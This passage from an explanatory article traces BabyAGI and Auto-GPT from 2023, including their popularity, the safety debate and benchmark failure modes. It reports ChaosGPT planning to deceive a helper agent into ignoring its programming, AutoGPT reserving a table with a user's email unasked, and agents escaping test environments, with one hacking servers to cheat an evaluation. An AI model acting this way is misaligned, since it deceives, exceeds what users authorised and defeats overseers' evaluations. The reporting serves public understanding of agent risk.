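Nakajima's next versions changed many of these features. BabyBeeAGI managed tasks with one larger, more complex GPT-4 prompt, which made it slower and caused occasional errors, according to E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion*, an entry in a directory of AI agents. BabyCatAGI, at about 300 lines, made a more basic change. According to E2B, it creates tasks only once and then works through the resulting list. Because nothing adds to the list, the program must eventually stop. Each task can also list the earlier tasks it depends on, so that the program passes along their results. The program has a search tool and combines the results into a report when the tasks are done.

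Nakajima had released seven further iterations by October 2024, according to Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* (2024). That autumn he moved the original to an archive and gave its name to a different kind of program. In his introduction to the new program, preserved in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, he warns that he "has never held a job as a developer" and that the program isn't meant for production use.

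Nakajima writes on the new *BabyAGI*'s page that trying to expand the old one convinced him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". The new program stores functions, which are small reusable pieces of code, in a database and records which functions depend on which others. Given a request to fetch a sports score and email it, for example, the program first checks whether an existing function will do. If not, it has the model break the job into smaller functions, write the missing ones and combine them. It saves the new functions so that later requests can use them.

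The program can also create its own tasks, as the original did. Given a description of a user, such as a salesperson at a software company, it generates tasks that this person might ask for and writes functions to handle them. This time the user sets the number of tasks in advance (three in Nakajima's example). He cautions that the code the program writes is minimal and that these features may not work as intended.

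A smaller relative, BabyAGI 2o, also writes its own tools. SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o* describes how the agent turns the model's output into Python functions, installs the packages they need, and tries again when one fails. Error messages from running the code give the model evidence that a task isn't done, which the 2023 script could not provide.

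## Why did so many people build these agents in 2023?

The rush to build self-prompting agents began within weeks of GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023. Nakajima described his first agent on March 28, and Richards uploaded Auto-GPT on March 30. By mid-April Auto-GPT had reached the top of the trending list on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In October its developers announced they had raised $12 million. The venture capital firm Redpoint says it first invested in AutoGPT in that year's seed round.

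### The star counts

A star on GitHub is a bookmark and a sign of approval. Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily email about popular projects, first featured Auto-GPT on April 2. Later star totals come from *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 agent projects, and from *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, Star History's page tracking Auto-GPT's stars.

| Date | Total stars | Gain that day | Source |
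|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2023 | 2,104 | 1,509 | Changelog Nightly |
| April 9, 2023 | 19,394 | 1,764 | Changelog Nightly |
| April 12, 2023 | 35,559 | 6,870 | Changelog Nightly |
| April 13, 2023 | 50,278 | 11,969 | Changelog Nightly |
| March 2026 | 182,405 | | Zhang and colleagues |
| November 1, 2026 | about 187,900 | | Star History |

Auto-GPT gained 111,967 GitHub stars in April 2023 alone, about 61% of the total it had three years later. By the autumn of 2026 it was gaining about 200 a week.

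In April 2023, Auto-GPT was the fastest-growing project on GitHub. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called it "number one on GitHub", though other projects had more stars in total. Stable-diffusion-webui, a program for generating images, had 63,213 on April 12.

Zhang and colleagues flagged 16.8% of Auto-GPT's stars as anomalous, a possible sign of fake accounts, but most of the flags probably just reflect how many people arrived at once. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. For Auto-GPT, 61% of all stars arrived in such busy hours, when an empty profile was enough to trigger the flag. Accounts with empty profiles gave 27.6% of all stars and, by the study's counts, at most 27.7% of those in the busy hours. A burst of fake accounts with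 empty profiles would have raised the second figure.

Contributing code to a project takes more commitment than starring it on GitHub, which takes one click. Auto-GPT had 9.4 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41.2 for LangChain. More than 65% of the people who contributed to Auto-GPT in its first six months never did so again, although about 55% of LangChain's early contributors didn't return either. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that BabyAGI's popularity on GitHub didn't lead to sustained use in other projects. Neither the contributor figures nor that study includes people who only ran the programs on their own computers.

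### Why agents became easy to build

People built these agents partly because GPT-4 could keep to a reply format, which it did fairly reliably in stevenic's rewritten program. That can't be the whole explanation, because Auto-GPT's mid-April code used GPT-3.5 for its main loop, and Mowshowitz, who didn't have proper access to GPT-4, mentions GPT-3.5 as the substitute. GPT-4's release may have mattered as much for the excitement it caused as for what it added to the agents.

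People outside AI companies could also use these models by paying per token. Richards ran a small company that applied video game techniques to other fields, and Nakajima was an investor who was new to GitHub. At GPT-4's prices that spring (3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 of reply), a run of 50 calls with 3,000-token prompts and 500-token replies cost about $6. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, contrasts the free agents with two startups trying to build commercial AI assistants. Adept had raised $415 million and Inflection $225 million.

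The programs were short, especially BabyAGI. According to Mowshowitz, Nakajima had GPT-4 write both the code for his agent and the article about it. Kahn attributes BabyAGI's popularity partly to its whimsical name and to its code being simpler than Auto-GPT's. Nakajima had cut the program down so that others could build on it. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* mentions versions by other programmers that worked on several tasks in parallel, created further agents, wrote code or controlled robots. The original's lack of tools may have encouraged this, since it left an obvious improvement to make.

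### An AI co-founder

Before Auto-GPT or BabyAGI came out, people were already running a similar loop by hand. On March 15, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told GPT-4 that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, quickly and legally. Fall promised to follow its instructions, except for manual labor, and to report the current cash total. He set up a website about eco-friendly products on GPT-4's instructions, and posted updates on Twitter as he went.

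Fall had more than 96,000 followers by March 19, up from fewer than 4,000 a few weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023). Others took up the "HustleGPT challenge", and Mollman predicted that more people would find an audience by sharing what they did with AI.

Nakajima noticed this trend and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a whole company by itself. He told Kahn that he built a prototype and tweeted about it, and that a friend then came up with the name BabyAGI. He realized only afterwards that it would work better as a general-purpose agent than as a startup founder.

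In the Fast Company article, Nakajima gives a slightly different account, saying he wanted to automate his routine research as an investor. He described his working day as doing the first task on his list, adding tasks as they came up, and reordering them at night. The two accounts are compatible, and the second explains BabyAGI's design, because its three model calls correspond to these three steps.

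Richards started with the more modest goal of having an agent email him AI news every day, and found that existing models struggled with long-term planning. But Auto-GPT was described on GitHub as an agent that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth", which probably appealed to the same people as HustleGPT.

### Demonstrations

On April 1, Richards tweeted that Auto-GPT could now write and run Python scripts, and that this let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". Gizmodo reproduces the tweet and also mentions an agent that phoned a pizza place and ordered. Auto-GPT did have the new feature, but running a script is very different from improving the agent or the model behind it.

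Zhang and colleagues attribute the surge in stars in April largely to demonstrations on social media. They don't test this explanation against others, though the timing fits. Auto-GPT suited video because it displayed the model's thoughts, plan and self-criticism before each action. Viewers could watch it plan a business without learning whether the business made money.

### What people tried

Many of the early uses were in business. Kahn describes videos of people using BabyAGI to find sales prospects, and reports that others used Auto-GPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Several people had agents write, test and debug software. Developer Sully Omar wanted market research on waterproof shoes, but his agent drifted to shoelaces.

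Mowshowitz first said Auto-GPT had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then called that not quite fair, since some users said it did market research faster than GPT-4 or Bing alone. He was struck by how few people were sharing finished work. He thought most were still setting up their agents or building tools for them.

### ChaosGPT

The best-known experiment, ChaosGPT, had no practical purpose. In early April an anonymous user told a modified Auto-GPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, among other goals. It ran in continuous mode, without anyone approving its actions, and used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

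Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the run step by step. The model first wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and the scaffold ran a Google search for them. From a news article, the model picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

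It then started a helper agent, apparently also running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main agent planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming, but when this failed, it went back to searching Google. Whether GPT-3.5 refused therefore seems to have depended on the prompt. The helper's refusal didn't stop the loop, because the main agent could treat it as another obstacle.

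By the time Vice published its article, the only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video got more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

### Was it good to experiment?

Mowshowitz regarded future agents as a possible threat to human survival, but he still thought it was better to build agents in 2023 than to wait. In his view, the safest course would be not to turn language models into agents at all, but people were clearly going to do it anyway. If they waited, models would keep improving until someone added a scaffold to a very powerful one, and dangerous agents would arrive suddenly.

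He used the term "agent overhang" for this gap between what models could do as agents and what people had so far made them do. He thought that building agents from each model as it came out would keep the gap small. Agents would then improve in steps, and their early failures would act as "fire alarms", letting people correct mistakes while the models were still weak. He therefore wanted many kinds of experiments, including tests of whether an agent would try to take over the world of a video game.

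The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, was more worried. In *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it agrees that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do serious harm, but describes agents with less human oversight as a step towards dangerous uses of AI. It also points to the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take an action alone, the least cautious of them decides what happens. Once an agent capable of severe harm is widely available, a single person can ask it to cause that harm.

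Open source makes this problem harder to contain. Nobody could recall Auto-GPT's code after thousands of people had copied it, but OpenAI could still close a user's account. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that such agents might eventually run on free, open models as capable as GPT-4. Closing an OpenAI account would not stop those agents. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, could easily imagine agents that would be difficult to control, but he considered the most immediate risk to be users accidentally running up large bills with OpenAI.

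A supporter of early experiments could reply that there will always be reckless users, and that it is better for them to try their worst ideas on GPT-3.5 than on a much stronger model. This is a good defense of experiments that someone would have run anyway, but a weaker one of publishing a scaffold that is much earlier or better than what others would have built. Publishing such a scaffold could attract money and talent to agents and leave less time to prepare for dangerous ones.

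An agent's failure doesn't necessarily alarm people either, and those who laugh at a weak agent may conclude that agents are harmless. When a member of Auto-GPT's online community posted the ChaosGPT video with the comment "This is not funny", Vice's reporter wrote in his article that for now he had to disagree.

The writer Sarah Constantin raised a doubt that applies to both sides, arguing that programs like Auto-GPT were not agents in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk. She said they lacked a causal model of the world and goals that would survive a change in how they understood it, and she didn't expect AI to acquire these in the 2020s. If she was right, people would learn little from early experiments about the dangerous systems of the future. Mowshowitz replied that better scaffolds and better models would probably supply both, and that people would keep trying because there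 was money to be made from working agents.

### What happened later

The history supports Mowshowitz's premise that people would build agents regardless. Nakajima and Richards published similar designs two days apart, both built from parts that researchers had been developing for years. If neither had done so, someone else probably would have soon afterward.

He was also right that agents would remain severely limited for a while, without a string of major accomplishments or major incidents. But he was apparently wrong to predict that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents that nobody could control or shut down. No well-known case from that year fits that description.

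There is some evidence that developers learned from the early failures. Zhang and colleagues note that later toolkits such as LangGraph and CrewAI added features that stop loops, recover from errors and ask a person for approval. These features help a user whose agent malfunctions, but they do much less to stop a user who, like ChaosGPT's creator, wants the agent to cause harm and can switch off the approval step.

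Much stronger models later caused more serious alarm. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. One agent broke into Hugging Face's production servers, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Mowshowitz had hoped for roughly this sequence, in which a limited failure prompts a response before a catastrophe. It is hard to tell whether the experiments of 2023 left anyone better prepared.

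The incidents also differ from the open-source disaster that critics feared, since they involved leading companies rather than hobbyists with a downloaded model. This is only modestly reassuring, because the unilateralist's curse concerns agents that can cause severe harm and are available to everyone, and the open models of 2026 were still some months behind the strongest hosted ones.

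## How well did the 2023 agents work, and why did they get stuck?

With GPT-4, Auto-GPT completed about half of a set of household tasks in a text game and a quarter of a set of online shopping tasks, but it correctly answered only one in twenty questions that mostly required web research. It did much worse with weaker models. The agents repeated steps, relied on facts they had made up, and often stopped before the job was done. Even an agent that rarely made these mistakes would have struggled with long tasks, because one uncorrected error can make all the later steps wrong.

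### Shopping and household tasks

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He tested Auto-GPT with four language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and the open model Vicuna. They gave the agent each task as its goal and the possible actions as tools. They also put one to three examples of tool use in the prompt, because the agent did poorly with instructions alone.

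The first test, WebShop, is a simulated store with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a request for a product, such as a pink two-pack of hair towels for under $20, and can search, click, go back and buy. It succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the request. To limit costs, Yang and colleagues used only 50 requests.

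The second test, ALFWorld, is a text game set in a house. The agent reads a description of a room and replies with commands like "go to countertop 1". One task is to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. The test consisted of 134 games.

For comparison, they ran small models trained by imitation learning, which means learning from demonstrations of these particular tasks. The success rates were:

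| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Trained imitation model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Always buying the first search result succeeded 6% of the time on WebShop. Vicuna scored zero because it couldn't follow Auto-GPT's reply format, so the test doesn't show whether it could have picked the right products.

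The shopping results are too close to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that Auto-GPT with GPT-4 outperformed the trained models. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 6 percentage points for 24% of 50 tasks. GPT-4's lead was 1.3 points, or less than one task.

The household results are much stronger evidence. The lead there was 18 points, with a standard error of about 4 points on each score. Auto-GPT also had fewer steps in which to finish, 35 compared with 50 for the imitation model. (On WebShop the limits were 20 and 100.)

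The shopping agents also differed in how often they bought something. GPT-4 made a purchase in 34 of the 50 tasks and got 12 right, while Claude made one in 48 and got 7 right. The imitation model made a purchase every time, so it earned more partial credit than GPT-4, but Yang and colleagues point out that a real shopper might prefer no purchase to a wrong one.

Claude and GPT-3.5 did especially badly when a household task left steps unstated. For example, they might be told to heat a mug and put it on the countertop, but not how to heat it. Yang and colleagues suspected that examples of complete games would have helped, but they didn't test this.

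### Suggestions from a second model

Yang and colleagues then added the imitation model's suggestions to Auto-GPT's prompt at each step. They instructed the language model to treat the suggestions as a reference and make its own judgment.

On WebShop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% without suggestions to 30% with one suggestion per step and 32% with five. GPT-3.5's rose from 12% to 20% and 23%, and Claude's from 14% to 24% and 22%. With 50 tasks, GPT-4's gain of 8 points could easily be chance, but the improvement in all three models is stronger evidence that suggestions helped. Random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success rate to 6%, so the content of the suggestions probably mattered.

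The advice was worse on ALFWorld, where the imitation model often suggested the same useless action repeatedly. With the advice, GPT-4 won 69 games instead of 65 and Claude won 12 instead of 11, but GPT-3.5 dropped from 10 to 4. All three models rejected more than three quarters of the suggestions. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 could pick out the useful ones, but GPT-3.5 was easily misled.

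### General questions

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but take some work. One of the easier ones is how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Harder questions need more steps and a combination of tools. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) report in *GAIA* that people answered 92% correctly and that GPT-4 got 15% when a person chose suitable plugins for each question.

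The team, which included a researcher from AutoGPT, also ran AutoGPT with GPT-4. They called its results disappointing and noted that it was slow. *Eliza* (2025), which describes a later agent, lists scores for both AutoGPT and GPT-4 alone:

| | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68% | 1.89% | 0% | 4% |

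Judging by the percentages, these scores seem to come from the roughly 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team kept secret. If so, AutoGPT answered about three more questions correctly than GPT-4 did without tools. It did better on the easiest questions and slightly worse on the next level.

This comparison is valuable because it uses the same model with and without the agent. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings were holding GPT-4 back. The better score with plugins fits this explanation, although a person did part of the agent's work in that test. Agents have since improved greatly, and by October 2025 the best one in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions.

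### Minecraft and mathematics

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced an agent of the same name that plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write code. For comparison, they also built their own version of AutoGPT for the game. In this version, GPT-4 split a goal into subgoals, then worked on each in a loop, with access to the game's state and any error messages.

This AutoGPT made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three of its runs, but slowly. It needed an average of 92 rounds of prompting to make its first wooden tool, compared with 6 for Voyager. It never made a diamond tool, while Voyager made one in one run out of three.

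Wang and colleagues then set four new tasks in a fresh world: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. With three attempts at each task, AutoGPT failed all 12 and Voyager succeeded every time. Voyager keeps a library of programs that have worked before. When AutoGPT could use this library too, it succeeded in 4 of the 12 attempts.

The library can't explain most of the gap, however, because Voyager succeeded in 11 attempts without it. GPT-4 split the tasks into subgoals for both agents, but one important difference is that Voyager used a separate call to GPT-4 to check whether the agent had completed each task.

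In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report a very small mathematics test in which several systems tried two hard competition problems three times each. Their own toolkit for building agents, also called AutoGen, got five of the six attempts right. AutoGPT got none. It wrote code to calculate the answer but left out the `print` command, so the result never appeared, and it didn't correct this. A person had to run the code by hand.

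These two problems came from a set of 5,000, of which GPT-4 alone could solve 55%. The model could therefore do a good deal of math, but AutoGPT couldn't get an answer back from its own code. After preliminary tests, Wu and colleagues also judged unmodified BabyAGI unsuitable for math problems.

The Minecraft and mathematics results come from teams that were promoting their own agents and had little reason to get the best out of AutoGPT. The GAIA team had no rival agent to promote, but it also found that AutoGPT did poorly.

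### Trials by reporters and users

Will Knight, a reporter for *Wired*, asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one.

Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, had more success. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, O'Dell describes asking AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When Google didn't give suitable results, the agent changed its code to try another search engine, which surprised and impressed O'Dell. The test took a couple of hours and cost less than 20 cents.

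AutoGPT also used O'Dell's email address to reserve a table, although O'Dell had only asked it to find a restaurant. Given the same request, AgentGPT, a similar agent that runs in a web browser, returned a list of restaurants and a booking website. O'Dell later read the warnings about continuous mode and deleted AutoGPT.

### Repeated steps

A language model computes its reply from the prompt, so similar prompts tend to produce similar replies, especially at a low temperature. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0.01, close to the minimum.

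An agent can get stuck when it tries a command that changes nothing and the record of the attempt then drops out of the prompt. The next prompt will look much like the earlier one, so the model will probably choose the same command again. Auto-GPT was prone to this because its prompt had little room for recent history. BabyAGI could repeat a task for a similar reason. For example, it looked up San Francisco's average wind speed twice.

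An agent can also repeat an action even when the prompt shows that it just failed. In one ALFWorld game, where the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, GPT-3.5 had just tried to go to shelf 2, where it already was, and the game had replied that nothing happened. The imitation model then suggested going to shelf 2 again.

GPT-3.5 followed the suggestion. It wrote that it should check the shelf again in case it had missed something, and added the self-criticism that it should have been "more thorough in my examination of shelf 2 the first time". It then gave the command to go to shelf 2, which wasn't on the list of available actions. In a run without the suggestion, it moved on to shelf 3.

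The model already had the information it needed, so more memory would not have solved this problem. The repeated suggestion made another visit to the shelf a more likely continuation. In this case, the self-criticism reinforced the mistake, but one example doesn't show whether self-criticism helps in general.

Agents other than scaffolded language models also get stuck in loops. The small imitation model, for example, sometimes went to the same shelf dozens of times in a row until it ran out of steps. Ordinary code can catch the simplest loops by comparing each new command with the last few, but this check would miss an agent that keeps rewording the same search.

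### Invented facts

Anything false that a model writes in its self-talk stays in the record, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

One WebShop request was for a folding faux-leather storage box, 60 by 40 by 40 centimeters, for less than $160. The imitation model suggested an item from the search results, and GPT-4 accepted it, writing that the item "matches the size, material, and price requirements". But the item's title, which the page cut off, gave a size beginning "40x40x". Another faux-leather box on the same page had the right dimensions in its title and cost $100, although the title didn't mention folding.

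The item may have come in other sizes, and GPT-4's plan included looking at the details before buying, so it could still have found a mistake. But the next prompt already contained the statement that the size was right, and a model that continues from that statement may be less likely to check.

An invented fact does more harm when nothing later contradicts it. In Minecraft, GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. The agent wasted time on such tasks, but it could never obtain the sword. A market research agent that invents a competitor's price gets no such correction, because it can finish its report with the false number.

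### Vague goals

Many early users gave their agents goals such as increasing net worth or growing a Twitter account, with no target amount or deadline. An agent can always do more towards such a goal, and it has no clear way to tell whether its last step helped. Splitting the goal into subgoals doesn't solve this if the subgoals are just as vague, like "research the market".

The Minecraft experiments show how much a specific goal can matter. Voyager's overall aim was to discover as many different things as possible, but GPT-4 turned this into a series of concrete tasks suited to the agent's situation and items. When Wang and colleagues replaced this series with a random one, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items. Two simpler agents, including one based on ReAct, made almost no progress, which the researchers put down partly to how abstract the aim was.

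Vagueness caused a different problem in Lyon. A person who asks for a restaurant with a free table may well want a reservation, but may also want to compare a few places first. The agent acted on one interpretation without asking which the user meant.

Writing a goal that a program can test is hard even for people who set out to do it. The GAIA team wanted questions with a single correct answer, and had two more people answer each one as a check. Only 68% passed unchanged, and the team had to correct or remove the rest. They estimated that each question took two hours of work in total.

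### Stopping at the wrong time

An agent has to decide when it has finished, and the weaker models were very bad at this. In ALFWorld, Auto-GPT with Claude ended 106 of the 134 games before running out of steps, but it had completed the task in only 11 of them. GPT-3.5 did about as badly.

GPT-4 was much more accurate. It ended 58% of the games itself and succeeded in 48.5%, so it should have been right about five out of six times when it ended a game. Yang and colleagues give a lower figure, 63%, which doesn't fit their other two numbers. Either way, GPT-4 sometimes stopped without completing the task.

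The imitation model never made this mistake, but only because the game signaled when it had succeeded. Auto-GPT had to judge that for itself. Most real tasks don't come with such a signal.

Agents also failed to stop when they should have. BabyAGI kept researching wind speeds after its first task had produced the weather report. O'Dell describes AutoGPT as continuing until it completes the task, runs out of money, or is told to stop. A limit on the number of steps prevents endless runs, but it doesn't detect whether the task is finished.

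Separately checking whether a task is complete can help a lot. When Wang and colleagues removed this check from Voyager, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. The check was itself a call to GPT-4, so it made mistakes too. For example, it sometimes failed to recognize that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

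| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Small differences between models at each step therefore become large ones over a whole task, and a model that usually chooses a sensible next step can still fail almost every task. A typical short ALFWorld game, such as finding a cloth, cleaning it and putting it on the countertop, takes about ten actions. If every game took ten and allowed no mistakes, GPT-4's overall score of 48.5% would correspond to choosing a correct action 93% of the time, and Claude's 8.2% to 78%. These per-step figures are only illustrative, because the real games varied in length and allowed some mistakes.

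This may also explain why the demonstrations of spring 2023 were so much more impressive than the test results. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would usually get through the three or four steps a viewer might watch, but would have a less than even chance of getting through 14.

### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward because one agent's single step may be another's five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the time a person would need for it. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of this human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

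*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Researchers also call this length the agent's time horizon. If each step takes a person one minute and the agent is 95% reliable at each, its half-life is about 13.5 minutes.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating itself.

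The model also gives the longest task an agent can do at a higher level of reliability. For a success rate *q*, the length is *T* × log₂(1/*q*), which is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds.

Ord compared the model with data from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Its best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. The half-life model predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes instead of 15, a difference within the margin of error.

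Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The data came from later agents than the original Auto-GPT, but the 2023 failures match this description well.

### What would break the model

The calculation's most obvious omission is that agents can fix their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

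This kind of repair makes the half-life longer but doesn't change the shape of the curve, because the chance of lasting damage stays the same at every step. A reliable test at the end of a task does change the shape. If an agent with a 36% chance of success can detect failure and start again, its chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%, provided the attempts are independent. Attempts often aren't independent, though. AutoGPT left out the `print` command in every attempt at both math problems, so a few more attempts would probably have failed the same way.

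People don't seem to follow the half-life model. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, the data may have mixed people of different ability, with the strongest accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

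In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* = 1, this is the original model. When *k* is below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks, but it is also lower on short ones. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, which gives these success rates:

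| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times *T* | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce this curve even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes, and the agent's failure rate is constant within each task. The agent would complete 45% of the 40-minute tasks and 36% of the 80-minute ones. If all the tasks had the same half-life, a 45% success rate at 40 minutes would fall to 20% (45% squared) at 80 minutes. The rate falls more slowly in the mixed case because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

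*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Success rates for tasks of different lengths can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, even when *k* is well below 1. Running each task several times helps to distinguish hard tasks from bad luck.

Reading these curves as a record of what happens during a task assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao also tested this assumption, in four experiments with two open models. Each experiment compared accuracy on identical first steps when the model had to do only those steps and when it had to do twice as many. Average accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the prompt.

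For agents like Auto-GPT, this means a long task can be harder from the first step, before any mistakes can compound. An agent given its whole goal, a long list of commands and old results may do worse at a simple search than it would if the search were its only task.

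## Does the written self-talk help the agent, and does it show why the agent acts?

Writing down thoughts before acting helped agents considerably in the best-known early test, though later work casts doubt on how much the content of those thoughts matters. Self-criticism is less reliable. It helps most when it responds to new evidence, such as a failed test, and without such evidence it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Self-talk often shows what an agent is about to do, but it can leave out what decided the agent's choice.

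### Acting with and without thoughts

In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues ran the same agent with and without written thoughts, on the household games and simulated shop that Yang and colleagues later used to test Auto-GPT. They gave PaLM, a large Google model, worked examples of each kind of task. For the version without thoughts, they removed only the thoughts from the examples.

On WebShop, written thoughts raised the agent's success rate on 500 requests from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts. On ALFWorld, across six sets of examples, the best success rate rose from 45% without thoughts to 71% with them. Even the worst set with thoughts, at 48%, beat the best set without them.

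Some thoughts were more useful than others. The agent's best score on ALFWorld was 53% when its thoughts could only restate its goal and current subgoal. In that version, it could not use thoughts to judge whether a subgoal was complete, choose the next one, or guess where an object was likely to be. Without any thoughts, the agent often lost track of what had already happened.

Thoughts helped much less in answering questions using Wikipedia, raising the score from 25.7% to 27.4%. On the same questions, two smaller PaLM models did worse when they had to produce both thoughts and actions than with any of the three simpler formats.

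### Placebo thoughts

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether the content of the thoughts caused the improvement. They rewrote the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples in several ways. In one version they put all the advice in a single thought at the start. In another they replaced each thought with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task.

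| Thoughts in the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between actions, as in *ReAct* | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Placebo | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |

The three OpenAI models did about as well with the placebo as with real thoughts, or better. Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts had little influence. Claude Opus is a serious exception, since its score fell by almost half with the placebo. The scores for GPT-4 and Claude are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each may come from as few as 30 games. If so, GPT-4's improvement could easily be due to chance, but Claude's drop probably isn't.

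The similarity between the examples and the task mattered more. Success rates fell sharply when the examples came from a different kind of household task, even though the rooms and commands were the same. Yao and colleagues used matching examples both with and without thoughts, so this drop doesn't invalidate their comparison. But it makes their result harder to apply to Auto-GPT, whose users could enter any goal and whose standard prompt had no worked examples. Neither study shows how much Auto-GPT's reasoning and plan fields helped.

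### Lessons from failed attempts

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write a lesson after each failed attempt and read it before the next one:

```
repeat:
    attempt = run the agent on the task, with the stored lessons
    verdict = evaluate(attempt)
    if verdict is success: stop
    lesson  = ask the model what went wrong
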